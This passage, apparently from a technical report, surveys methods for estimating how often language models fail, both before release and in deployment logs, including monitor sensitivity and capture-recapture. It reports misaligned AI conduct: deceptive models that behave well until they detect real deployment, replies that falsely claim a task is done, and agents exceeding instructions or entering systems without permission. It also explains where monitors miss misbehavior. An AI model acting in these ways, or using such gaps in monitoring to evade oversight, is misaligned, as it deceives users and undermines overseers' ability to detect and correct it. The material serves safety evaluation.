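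(10 × 1/1,000,000)/1,000 = 1 in 100 million.

The hard part is finding out which inputs to make more common, which requires a search for inputs that produce the target.

The second approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an input that produces the target. The evaluator records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to activity that would produce the target. In one version, the evaluator splits the final internal state for each input into a part that favors the target token and a remainder, then combines each of these parts with every remainder. A thousand inputs give a million combinations. If three of them produce the target, the estimate is three in a million, even if none of the 1,000 inputs produced it.

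This calculation treats the two parts as independent. If the states that most favor the target usually favor some other token even more, the combinations will include states that no real input produces, and the estimate will be too high.

Importance sampling gave the more accurate estimates in Wu and Hilton's experiments, which were deliberately simple. The experiments looked for a single token, which a program can recognise without a fallible grader. They also used small models, which need so little compute that researchers can run them billions of times to learn the true frequency of an event that happens once in a billion inputs.

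Wu and Hilton, who worked at the Alignment Research Center, were mainly concerned with worst-case behavior. A failure that almost never happens on one set of inputs can become common when the inputs change. Their paper, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, relates the single-token problem to a "catastrophe detector", a test of whether an action the model proposes would cause large-scale harm. In principle, the evaluator could replace the target token with that test and estimate the probability of catastrophe.

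Activation extrapolation, which uses a model's internal activity, is less accurate than importance sampling but may be more promising for detecting deceptive models. A deceptive model might behave well until it saw a sign of real deployment that testers couldn't reproduce. Importance sampling would then find no failing inputs and estimate the risk as zero, while activation extrapolation might still detect some risk. But no one has shown that it would work in such a case, and the model's internal activity when it fails might be nothing like its activity on ordinary inputs.

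### Later work on the same problem

Importance sampling already has this weakness in small models. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest, importance sampling often found no input that produced the output, so it estimated the probability as zero.

Zero estimates also complicate the original comparison. Wu and Hilton scored their estimates with a formula called Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability P and an estimate E, it is

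P/E − ln(P/E) − 1

The formula penalizes underestimates more than overestimates: an estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that an evaluator in a real deployment wouldn't have those probabilities. It is therefore unclear whether importance sampling would still outperform the other methods without the adjustment.

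Parulekar and Liu proposed a score that stays finite at zero and a method that searches the model's internal states in stages instead of assuming that their parts are independent. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the best earlier one in one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in a two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, the older activation method could do better because it tended to overestimate rare events. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model might reasonably prefer that bias, but it could mislead a developer comparing two models.

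Other work tries to reduce the computation needed to search for inputs. Wu and Hilton's importance sampling included a Markov chain version, which repeatedly changes an input and favors changes that bring it closer to the target. *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs* (Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) adds delayed acceptance. In general, this technique uses a fast approximate test to reject most of the poor changes, then runs the full test on the rest and corrects for the first stage. If the fast test rejects 80 of every 100 changes, the full test runs only 20 times. The chain can then take more steps with the same amount of computation, but delayed acceptance doesn't by itself help it reach dangerous inputs that are unlike any it has visited.

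### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Splitting replaces one difficult estimate with several easier ones. A probability of 0.0003 is hard to measure directly, but it equals 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate each of those factors roughly. Liu and colleagues apply splitting to the writing of a reply to one fixed prompt. Subset simulation, a method engineers developed to study structural failures, can apply it to the prompts themselves.

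Suppose a failure is a runaway reply of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power and time. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and measure the replies. The longest tenth have at least 900 tokens.
2. Keep the 100 prompts that produced those replies and alter them repeatedly to make 900 more, rejecting any change that brings the reply below 900 tokens. The new set represents the riskiest tenth of the original distribution.
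3. Find the length that only a tenth of the new set exceeds, say 1,700 tokens, and repeat the process. Do the same again at 8,000 tokens.
4. Count the replies in the final set that reach 20,000 tokens. If 30% do, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003.

The rule for altering prompts must also favor those common in the original distribution. Otherwise the later sets would drift towards prompts that cause long replies but almost never occur.

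The procedure uses 3,700 prompts. A random sample of that size would contain about one failure. If the prompts in each set were independent, the final estimate would have a relative standard error of about 17%, and random sampling would need about 114,000 prompts to match it. The real saving is smaller because later prompts are altered copies of earlier ones, so they are not independent.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies subset simulation to language models in a system called RareTrap. Ordinary text is awkward to alter in small steps, so RareTrap represents each prompt as 200 random numbers. A fixed formula converts these into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model, and a slight change to the numbers may change a few of the tokens. The evaluator needs only the tested model's replies, not access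 to its internals. However, the formula does not ensure that the tokens form sentences.

They used RareTrap to estimate how often such prompts cause replies of at least 20,000 tokens. The table gives results for five open models, with prompts built from either the tested model's own vocabulary or Qwen3-0.6B's.

| Tested model | Own vocabulary | Qwen3-0.6B vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% |
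| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Across ten open models and two behaviors (the other was extreme repetition), the event was common enough in 16 of the 40 estimates to measure from the first 200 random prompts, without splitting.

The rate for Nemotron Nano 9B changed almost 60-fold with the choice of vocabulary. The formula for turning numbers into tokens also made a large difference. In a separate comparison using the same model, vocabulary and random numbers, at least half of the replies hit the length limit with one formula, while 95% of replies had no more than 843 tokens with another.

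RareTrap also works on commercial models. With prompts built from the Qwen3-0.6B vocabulary, the estimated rate of runaway replies was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high setting. In nearly every GPT-5.4 reply that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used up all the tokens and the model returned no visible text. Claude's provider blocked 73% of the initial random prompts with its safety filter. A product that blocked that share of its customers' messages would be unusable, so these prompts must be very different from ordinary ones.

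Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures are "controlled reference measures, not […] estimates of deployment prevalence". They argue that a fixed set of prompts is still useful for comparing models, and that the prompts found in the later stages can help developers reproduce and fix a failure.

They checked four estimates against plain random sampling. In each case, the average of five RareTrap runs was within the 95% interval from plain sampling. This supports the arithmetic for the chosen prompts, but they don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer events, which they couldn't check. Like Dorman and colleagues' chain, subset simulation needs a graded score, and length is ideal for this.

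### A lower bound from searching

A search through more natural prompts can put a lower bound on the probability of a failure. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, introduced one such bound, the propensity bound, in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025). The lab trains AI agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behavior in open models such as Llama and Qwen.

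The agents learn by reinforcement, receiving a reward when a prompt works. If the behavior is very rare, almost every attempt fails and the agents have little to learn from. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's researchers explain that they solve this by sampling replies from a second model, called a proposal model, and using them to calculate a smoother reward. A prompt can then be rewarded for making the behavior more likely, even if the tested model never shows it in a sample.

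The calculation uses the same weights, w, as importance sampling. If every reply from the proposal model shows the behavior, the average of w estimates P, the tested model's probability of showing it. A lower bound comes from averaging the logarithms of the weights instead:

log P ≥ average of log w

The inequality holds because the average of several numbers' logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the numbers' average. If half the replies have a weight of 1/1,000 and half have a weight of 1/100,000, the average weight is about 1 in 2,000, while the bound is 1 in 10,000.

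If the proposal model misses some forms of the behavior, the lower bound becomes looser but still holds. An ordinary importance sampling estimate would then be too low, with no indication that it was only a minimum. However, if the grader counts harmless replies as failures, the true probability of failure could be below the bound.

More importantly, the bound applies to the prompts that the agents find. If a type of prompt makes up one in a million real messages and the model fails on it at least 1% of the time, the natural failure rate is at least 1 in 100 million. An evaluator who doesn't know how common the prompts are can conclude only that the rate is above zero. A realistic style doesn't solve this, because a message can sound natural even if hardly anyone sends it.

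Transluce also varies the features of successful prompts to see which matter. This could help an evaluator describe the risky type of prompt precisely enough to count such prompts in real traffic. Transluce's later catalog, *WeirdChat* (2026), contains more than 1,300 patterns of behavior in open models, from inventing a user's name to encouraging self-harm. These would be useful starting points for such a count, but the number of patterns isn't a failure rate.

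### From chosen prompts to real traffic

None of these studies compared its estimates with failures in live traffic. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of model-written prompts, and Angell and colleagues checked theirs against more rewordings of the same requests. These checks test how well the methods extrapolate within a chosen distribution, but not whether that distribution resembles what users send.

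An evaluator who knows how common a type of request is in real use can convert the test results into an estimate of how often the model fails in ordinary use, but only if people phrase such requests much like the test prompts. Angell and colleagues' rewordings showed how much phrasing can matter.

Starting with real conversations, as deployment simulation does, would be better. Extreme-value forecasting needs only a random sample of prompts, so it could use prefixes from an earlier model's traffic directly. Importance sampling over inputs also needs the exact probability of each prompt, which a collection of conversations doesn't provide. Subset simulation needs a way to alter prompts without making them unrepresentative. A language model trained on user messages could supply both the probabilities and the altered prompts, but it would probably be least accurate for very unusual messages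 such as the odd medical form.

Alternatively, Pernice and Aranguri suggest that an evaluator could draw a new real prefix for every reply instead of holding one prompt fixed, because their extrapolation method works with any pass-or-fail test. That would help with rare replies to common prompts, but it wouldn't make rare prompts appear more often.

Using real prefixes would take ten million replies if an evaluator drew 1,000 replies to each of 10,000 prefixes. Jones and colleagues propose stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the riskiest. Drawing 20 replies to each prefix and 1,000 more to the 100 that looked worst, for example, would reduce the total to 300,000. But a prompt with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 98% chance of showing no failures in its first 20 replies, so this shortcut would miss most such prompts.

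After release, a forecast of total failures would be easy to check against the number in a labelled sample of live replies. A forecast of the worst prompt's failure rate would be harder to check. A real prompt usually gets only one reply, so the evaluator would have to collect live prompts and run each of them many times.

Jones and colleagues suggest doing something similar throughout a deployment by tracking the highest failure probability among recent prompts and updating the forecast as new prompts arrive. The forecast would then extend only a short way beyond the latest data, and the sample would soon reflect changes in how people used the model.

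## Measuring failures in deployment logs

Once a model is in use, its developer can measure the failure rate on real traffic instead of forecasting it. This avoids the errors that come from simulating users, tools and product settings. However, developers can rarely analyse every conversation, and some failures leave no trace in the conversations they do analyse.

### Turning a log into a rate

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a chat assistant misstates the results of its web searches. The calculation has five steps:

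1. Define the eligible traffic, such as all replies to consumers from March 1 to 14.
2. Count the eligible replies. Here there are 40 million.
3. Draw a random sample of them, say 500,000, before looking at any labels.
4. Run a fixed grader on every sampled reply and correct the result for the grader's mistakes.
5. Divide the number of failures by the number of sampled replies. Publish the result with its interval, its denominator and a list of the excluded traffic.

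If the sample contains 150 failures, the rate is 30 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of 25 to 35. At that rate, the assistant would have misstated its search results about 12,000 times during the two weeks.

The meaning of a failure rate can depend on its denominator. If the assistant ran a search in only 10% of the sampled replies, the same 150 failures give a rate of 300 per 100,000 replies that used search, compared with 30 per 100,000 replies overall. Both rates are correct, but if people later ask for half as many searches, the overall rate will fall by half even though the model is just as likely to misstate each search.

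The failures must also come from the same traffic as the denominator. An evaluator who added 20 failures that users had reported elsewhere in the product would get 34 per 100,000, which is not the failure rate of any group of replies.

### Traffic the sample leaves out

Some users don't let a developer analyse their conversations, and some business contracts forbid it. Leaving out conversations, as the ChatGPT study by Williams and colleagues did, could change the estimated failure rate. For example, the study excluded temporary chats, and someone who wants to talk about suicidal thoughts may be more likely to open one.

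Suppose the eligible traffic makes up 80% of all replies and fails at a rate of 10 per 100,000, while the excluded 20% fails at 60 per 100,000. The overall rate is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 per 100,000,

which is twice the rate in the sample. A larger sample of eligible replies would only give a more precise estimate of 10. Without any evidence about the excluded traffic, the evaluator can conclude that the overall rate is at least 8 per 100,000, but the only certain upper limit is about 20,000 per 100,000, which assumes that every excluded reply is a failure.

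Evaluators can at least report how many replies each filter removes. They can also compare included and excluded traffic on features that don't require reading the messages, such as length, language and tool use. If the excluded conversations are three times as long as the included ones, for example, the sample probably underestimates failures that build up over many exchanges.

Researchers also exclude traffic that doesn't fit their question. Sharma and colleagues studied when Claude undermines people's judgment, and they screened out conversations in which the user had malicious aims, arguing that a model shouldn't empower such users. A study of how often Claude helps people do harm would need to keep those conversations.

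### Analysing private conversations

Users who have agreed to let a developer analyse their data may still not want its employees to read their conversations. Alex Tamkin and colleagues introduced an early tool to address this, Anthropic's Clio, in 2024. Clio uses language models to read the conversations and shows researchers only totals and general descriptions.

In the disempowerment study by Sharma and colleagues, for example, a model labelled each conversation and wrote a short description of the relevant behavior. A program converted the descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then grouped similar ones using k-means, a standard algorithm. A model then summarised each group without quoting anyone at length. One summary describes conversations in which users came to believe that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. Over 30 to 50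 or more exchanges, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED".

The labels provide the rates, and the groups can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for. But researchers who see only totals can't read a surprising conversation to check whether the grader made a mistake. They have to test the grader on conversations they have permission to read, which may not be typical. A summary of a very small group might also identify someone, so such a tool needs a minimum group size, which can hide the rarest failures.

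### Published rates

Developers have published several rates from real or replayed traffic, but the rates count different things. Some count failures by the model, some count users in risky situations regardless of the model's reply, and a few count signs of actual harm. One of the earlier rates is OpenAI's estimate of how often its models deceived users. It appeared in the system card for GPT-5, the report on tests and safeguards released with the model in August 2025. The table compares that estimate with later ones.

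| Source | Traffic | What was counted | Rate | Type of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 card | Conversations representative of real use | Deceptive replies | 4.8% (o3), 2.1% (GPT-5 Thinking) | Model failures |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | ChatGPT users active in a given week | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Risky situations |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | ChatGPT users active in a given week | Users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Risky situations |
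| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million Claude conversations, December 2025 | Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | Mostly model failures |
| Sharma and colleagues | Same conversations | Conversations with signs that beliefs had been distorted | 0.048% | Signs of harm |
| Williams and colleagues | 700,000 ChatGPT conversations, March 2026 | GPT-5.4 replies that falsely claimed to have completed a task | 0.26% | Model failures |
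| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 card | Replayed coding tasks from OpenAI staff | Final turns with misaligned behavior at severity 3 out of 4 | 0.01% | Model failures |

#### Deception

For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI used a monitor that read each model's reasoning and flagged replies that misrepresented either that reasoning or the model's actions. It flagged GPT-5 Thinking less than half as often as o3, an earlier reasoning model. The GPT-5 figure came from a near-final version, so it isn't strictly a count of failures in live use. It also counts minor deceptions together with more serious ones. GPT-5 did worse than o3 in only one category, deciding not to cite sources when instructed to, and in many of those cases it had no relevant source to cite.

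On an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations, the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive ones, and 81% of its flags were correct. If both figures also held for real traffic, the true rates of deception would be 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for GPT-5, close to the flag rates.

But the share of flags that are correct depends on how common deception was in the internal set. If half of the set had been deceptive, the monitor would have wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest cases. Its false alarm rate on real traffic must have been much lower, because it flagged only 2.1% of GPT-5's replies in total. So either less than a tenth of the internal set was deceptive, or its honest cases were unusually hard to judge. If the false alarm rate on real traffic was 1%, the true deception rates would be about 4.6% for o3 and 1.3% for GPT-5, a larger improvement than the published figures show.

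The later GPT-5.4 figures come entirely from live replies. Williams and colleagues tracked nine categories of misalignment and evaluation awareness. Their rates add up to 1,133 per 100,000, so at most 1.1% of replies fell into any category. That is about half of GPT-5's deception rate, but it doesn't show that deception halved, because the nine categories include behavior that isn't necessarily deceptive, such as asking for needless confirmation, and each category had its own grader.

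Comparisons between releases are more reliable when researchers use the same graders for all of them, as Williams and colleagues did. In live traffic, they found 11.4 hateful replies per 100,000 from GPT-5, 38.0 from GPT-5.1, 17.8 from GPT-5.2 and 39.0 from GPT-5.4. These differences could still be partly due to changes in what people asked.

#### Users in distress

The Decoder, a technology news site, applied OpenAI's October 2025 figures to roughly 800 million weekly users and calculated that about 560,000 people a week might show signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million suicidal tendencies. Some of those people may have received excellent replies. Others may not have been in distress, because OpenAI accepted some false positives to detect more real cases.

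OpenAI measured the model's failures in these conversations but published only relative changes. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of inadequate replies in challenging mental-health conversations by 65%. A fall from 20% to 7% and a fall from 2% to 0.7% are both 65% reductions, but the first leaves ten times as many inadequate replies. Clinicians also disagreed about which replies were desirable, agreeing with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

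Dividing a count of model failures by a count of risky situations from another study can give a failure rate above 100%. In October 2025, OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.03% of messages, or 30 per 100,000. In March 2026, Williams and colleagues found that 32.1 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance. Dividing the second figure by the first would give a failure rate of 107%. The studies covered different users, models and dates, and a model can encourage reliance in someone who has shown no sign of it.

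#### Disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues tried to measure failures, risky situations and harm in the same set of conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on several scales from none to severe.

A severe rating for potential to distort beliefs meant that Claude had, for example, confirmed a delusion or provided fabricated information, both of which are failures by the model. The ratings for value judgments and actions depended more on the user, who might, for instance, ask Claude to make every moral decision. The vulnerability rating, which was severe in about one in 300 conversations, describes only the user's situation.

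About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user in some way. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

To detect harm, the researchers looked for signs such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude wrote for them. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (95% interval: 0.045% to 0.052%) and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They regard these rates as likely lower bounds, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

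The narrow intervals don't account for grading errors. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that can include moderate cases rated as severe. Suppose 0.4% of conversations had moderate potential to distort beliefs and Opus rated one in ten of them as severe. That alone would produce a severe rate of 0.04%, more than half of the reported 0.076%. The screening step caused undercounting, because it dropped about 10% of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating on any scale.

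#### Coding agents

OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its own staff use, and people review mainly the transcripts that the monitor rates at severity 3 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 4. The rate in the GPT-5.5 system card comes from replaying employees' tasks with simulated tools, rather than from a direct count in those logs. OpenAI replayed the tasks with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Each model reached severity 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached severity 4.

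GPT-5.5 showed slightly more low-severity misbehavior, such as treating existing work as its own or starting to act when the user had only asked a question. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 card that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks. These findings concern what the models did, whether or not it caused damage.

OpenAI extended its misalignment monitoring to all external use of GPT-6 Astra with tools. Monitoring all of this traffic removes sampling error from its estimated failure rate but doesn't reduce the monitor's own errors.

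### Failures that never reach the count

A developer has no logs from people who run an open-weight model on their own computers. Even where logs exist, they may not show the damage. A user might lose money weeks after following bad advice, or an agent might delete a backup that nobody needs until the following year. An evaluator could find some of these cases by following up on a sample of tasks, for example by checking a month later whether programmers had to undo an agent's changes.

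Safeguards can also remove failures before anyone counts them. Suppose a model writes 50 harassing replies per 100,000 and a filter blocks 40, so users see 10. The next model writes 100, and a better filter blocks 90. Users still see 10, and a log of delivered replies wouldn't show that the new model writes harassing replies twice as often. The difference would matter if a business used the model without the filter.

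Evaluators should record blocked replies as well as delivered ones, and report the failure rate before and after filtering. The GPT-5.5 card estimates rates of disallowed content before filtering, and OpenAI expects the rates in the product to be lower.

A monitor may also miss new kinds of misbehavior. On 21 real internal transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as severity 3, its monitor assigned that level or higher in 97.6% of repeated readings. But if an earlier monitor had found those transcripts, they would be easier to detect than the failures that the earlier monitor missed. On 63 borderline transcripts, OpenAI's monitor assigned severity 3 or higher only 69% of the time.

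OpenAI simulated new kinds of misbehavior by removing categories from the monitor's instructions and rerunning it on examples from those categories. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3 or higher. Since people mainly reviewed transcripts rated 3 or 4, they would have missed most of these cases. OpenAI is developing extra stages that send unusual low-severity cases for further review.

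Changes in the model can also make a monitor less effective. The GPT-6 Astra card reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning a monitor can learn less about what the model is doing. Evaluators should therefore measure the monitor's sensitivity again before treating fewer flags as an improvement.

### Estimating the failures nobody found

Capture-recapture can estimate how many failures no detector caught. Biologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

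Suppose a monitor finds 40 incidents in a month, user reports reveal 30, and 12 incidents are on both lists. The monitor found 12 of the 30 reported incidents, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all incidents, its 40 incidents imply a total of 100. The general formula is

total = (found by monitor × found by reports)/found by both = (40 × 30)/12 = 100.

The two lists contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 remain undiscovered. If the product had two million conversations that month, the estimated rate is 5 incidents per 100,000 conversations, compared with 2 from the monitor's count alone.

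The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a small overlap. A 95% interval runs from about 75 to 144 incidents. An overlap of 8 would have given an estimate of 150, and an overlap of 16 would have given 75. Mistakes in matching also change the overlap. If four reports lacked the details needed to link them to the monitor's records, the evaluator would find an overlap of 8 instead of 12 and estimate 150. False alarms also inflate the estimate. If 14 of the monitor's 40 incidents weren't real failures and none of these were on the users' list, the estimate should be (26 × 30)/12 = 65.

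#### When the detectors aren't independent

The formula assumes that the monitor is equally likely to find an incident whether or not a user reports it. In practice, both the monitor and users are more likely to notice obvious incidents.

Suppose there are really 200 incidents, 60 obvious and 140 subtle. The monitor finds 30 of the obvious ones, users report 24, and 12 are caught by both. The monitor finds 10 of the subtle ones, users report 6, and the expected overlap is less than one. The combined counts are still 40, 30 and about 12, so the estimate is about 100, half the true number. If there were another 1,000 incidents that neither method could detect, the counts would be the same.

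The estimate can also be too high if the monitor blocks incidents before users see them. Suppose there are 100 incidents, and the monitor catches 40 and blocks 20 of those. Users see the other 80 and report 30% of them, which gives 24 reports. Only 6 of those are also on the monitor's list, so the estimate is (40 × 24)/6 = 160.

Users are especially unlikely to report failures they enjoy. Sharma and colleagues found that, in feedback submitted by Claude users, conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user were rated positively more often than average. If a monitor also misses flattering replies, capture-recapture will badly underestimate how many there are.

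Evaluators can reduce the problem by estimating obvious and subtle incidents separately. In the example, this gives the correct total of 60 for the obvious incidents. But the subtle incidents will most likely have no overlap, and the formula then requires dividing by zero.

A better approach is to replace user reports with a random sample of conversations that people read closely. Random selection doesn't depend on what the monitor flagged, so the two lists are independent as long as the readers recognise every failure. However, with 100 incidents in two million conversations, people would have to read 200,000 conversations to find about ten incidents. A developer could more easily apply capture-recapture to existing reports and treat the estimate as a warning that its monitor misses many incidents, without relying on the exact total.

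### Incidents without a denominator

In some of the best-known failures of 2026, AI agents entered outside computer systems without permission. Each case proves that such a failure is possible and can show how serious its consequences are. But a list of incidents doesn't provide a failure rate, because it omits comparable tasks that ended without an incident. Three incidents in 1,000 tasks would be a rate of 300 per 100,000, while three in ten million would be 0.03 per 100,000. Publicity also affects the number of known incidents, since people look harder for a problem after the first report.

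The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. At least one such action therefore occurred in 8.2% of runs, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 4.0% to 14.6%. The average number of actions per 100 runs was higher, at 15.6, because some runs had more than one.

The 8.2% rate can't be applied to ordinary deployment, because evaluators choose the tasks, tools and permissions in a test, while users and their employers choose them in real work. If the test gave agents more opportunities to exceed their instructions than most jobs do, 8.2% would be far too high an estimate for everyday use. If one real task in 10,000 resembled the test and agents behaved the same way in it, those tasks would add about 0.8 affected tasks per 100,000 to the natural failure rate. Sampling error alone gives a range of 0.4 to 1.5.

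## Whether red-team results predict natural failure rates

Developers and outside testers publish many more red-team results than natural failure rates. If the models that fail most under attack also failed most in ordinary use, red-team results could partly substitute for the missing rates. The evidence is thin and seems contradictory, partly because studies measure different kinds of correlation.

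### Three correlations

A red-team score could predict natural failure rates in three ways:

- Across models, if the models that fail more under attack also fail more in use. A customer choosing between rival products needs this correlation.
- Across behaviors within one model, if the behaviors that attackers cause most easily are also the most common in use. This would help a developer decide what to fix first.
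- Across successive releases, if a rise in the score for one behavior comes with a rise in its natural rate. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs this one.

One of these correlations can be high while another is zero, as in this invented example. Each cell shows the share of attacks that succeed, followed by the number of failures per 100,000 ordinary replies.

| Model | Insults | Violence | Extremism |
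|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, 60 | 20%, 20 | 10%, 5 |
| B | 32%, 50 | 22%, 16 | 12%, 4 |
| C | 34%, 60 | 24%, 20 | 14%, 5 |

Within each model, the three behaviors rank in the same order by attack score as by natural failure rate. For model A, the correlation between the two measures is 0.97. But for any single behavior, the correlation across models is exactly zero. Model C is the easiest to attack, yet it fails no more often in ordinary use than model A, which is the hardest. If A, B and C were successive releases of one product, the attack score would rise with each new release, while the natural failure rate would fall and then rise.

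Red-team scores can correlate strongly with natural failure rates across all models even when they don't correlate across a single company's releases. Suppose all of one company's models fail under about 40% of attacks and in about 80 of every 100,000 ordinary replies, while a rival's fail under about 10% and in about 20 of every 100,000. If the small differences between each company's releases are random, the correlation across all the models will be nearly perfect, but a change in the red-team score from one release to the next won't predict a change in the natural failure rate.

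### OpenAI's Challenging Prompts

OpenAI's system cards report results on Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In the closest direct test, Williams and colleagues checked whether changes in these results from one release to the next matched changes in ChatGPT's real failure rates, for nine kinds of disallowed content and three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). They did the same for deployment simulation, which replays a random sample of conversations. A change counts as large if the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

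| Method | Large changes predicted | Small changes predicted | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging Prompts | 7 of 13 | 9 of 14 | 16 of 27 |
| Deployment simulation | 12 of 13 | 8 of 14 | 20 of 27 |

Seven of 13 is 54%, close to chance. But the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 25% to 81%, so the prompts could be worse than chance or quite a good guide. The small changes are a poor test of either method because some were negligible. For example, the rate of violent content went from 11.3 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

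Three of the six misses on large changes were for extremism. None of the four models failed on any extremism prompt, so the score stayed at zero while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. The researchers counted these ties as misses. In the other ten cases the score did change, and it moved in the right direction in seven. The simulation was right in nine of the same ten.

The two methods disagreed on five of the 13 large changes, and the simulation was right each time. If the methods were equally good, all five disagreements would favor the same one about 6% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence because the disagreements aren't independent. Three were about extremism, and the other two were about help with violent wrongdoing.

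The scores also tended to move together across behaviors. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on the Challenging Prompts rose for all eight behaviors other than extremism, while the real rate rose for four of those eight and fell for the other four. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the score fell for all eight, while the real rate fell for only five. The scores therefore predicted little more than whether each release was worse or better overall. For GPT-5.4, the scores moved in different directions, and the two methods each predicted seven of nine changes correctly.

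The same figures can be used to check, roughly, whether the scores rank behaviors correctly within one model. Across the nine behaviors, the rank correlation between the Challenging Prompts score and the real rate was 0.50 for GPT-5, 0.58 for GPT-5.1, 0.40 for GPT-5.2 and 0.78 for GPT-5.4. With only nine behaviors, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and only GPT-5.4's does. Even GPT-5.4's scores put some behaviors in badly the wrong order. It produced disallowed sexual content eight times as often as graphic violence in real use, but it failed on 6.7% of the sexual prompts and 16.9% of the violent ones. That gap could come from the prompts, because collecting harder examples for one behavior raises its failure rate without any change in the model.

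The nine behaviors also account for only about a fifth of the flags that the researchers' graders raised in GPT-5.4's traffic. The prompt set doesn't cover the most common failures, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

### Converting scores to rates

To forecast an actual rate from the Challenging Prompts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each behavior:

log(real rate) = α × log(share of prompts failed) + β

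Doubling the share of failed prompts doubles the forecast rate if α is one and raises it by about 40% if α is a half. The researchers estimated α and β from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used GPT-5.4's score to forecast its rate.

Each line had only three points, and for some behaviors the results made little sense. For sexual content, the real rate had been highest for the model with the lowest score:

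| Model | Sexual prompts failed | Real rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.6% | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9% | 88.7 |

These points give an α of about −0.96, so a worse score produces a lower forecast. When GPT-5.4's score rose to 6.7%, the line predicted that the real rate would fall to 53.9, but it rose to 110.2. The score alone would have given the right direction. Help with violent wrongdoing also had a negative α.

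For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 failed on none of the prompts. With the researchers' usual correction for zero counts, the line forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. For extremism, the three earlier models had no failures to fit a line to. The forecast was 0.1 per 100,000 and the real rate was 4.6.

Deployment simulation scored better than these forecasts for six of the nine behaviors. The same sign-reversal test as before gave a p-value of 0.047 for the average difference in log-likelihood penalty.

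Williams and colleagues' forecasts from March gave a p-value of 0.135, and their revised forecasts from April gave 0.006. After seeing GPT-5.4's real rates, they found a mistake in how they had calculated the forecasts from the Challenging Prompts. Correcting it made those forecasts more accurate and raised the p-value to 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. They say that readers shouldn't treat this result as confirmation. The correction was legitimate, but researchers who already know the outcome may look harder for some mistakes than for others.

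The result also depends heavily on the fitted lines. The simulation's total penalty across the nine behaviors was 54.9 lower per 100,000 replies, and 53.4 of that came from sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism. Each method did better on three of the other six behaviors. The test therefore mainly shows that three points are too few for a reliable conversion. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's real rates would have given a median error of about 1.4x, compared with 1.9x using the lines.

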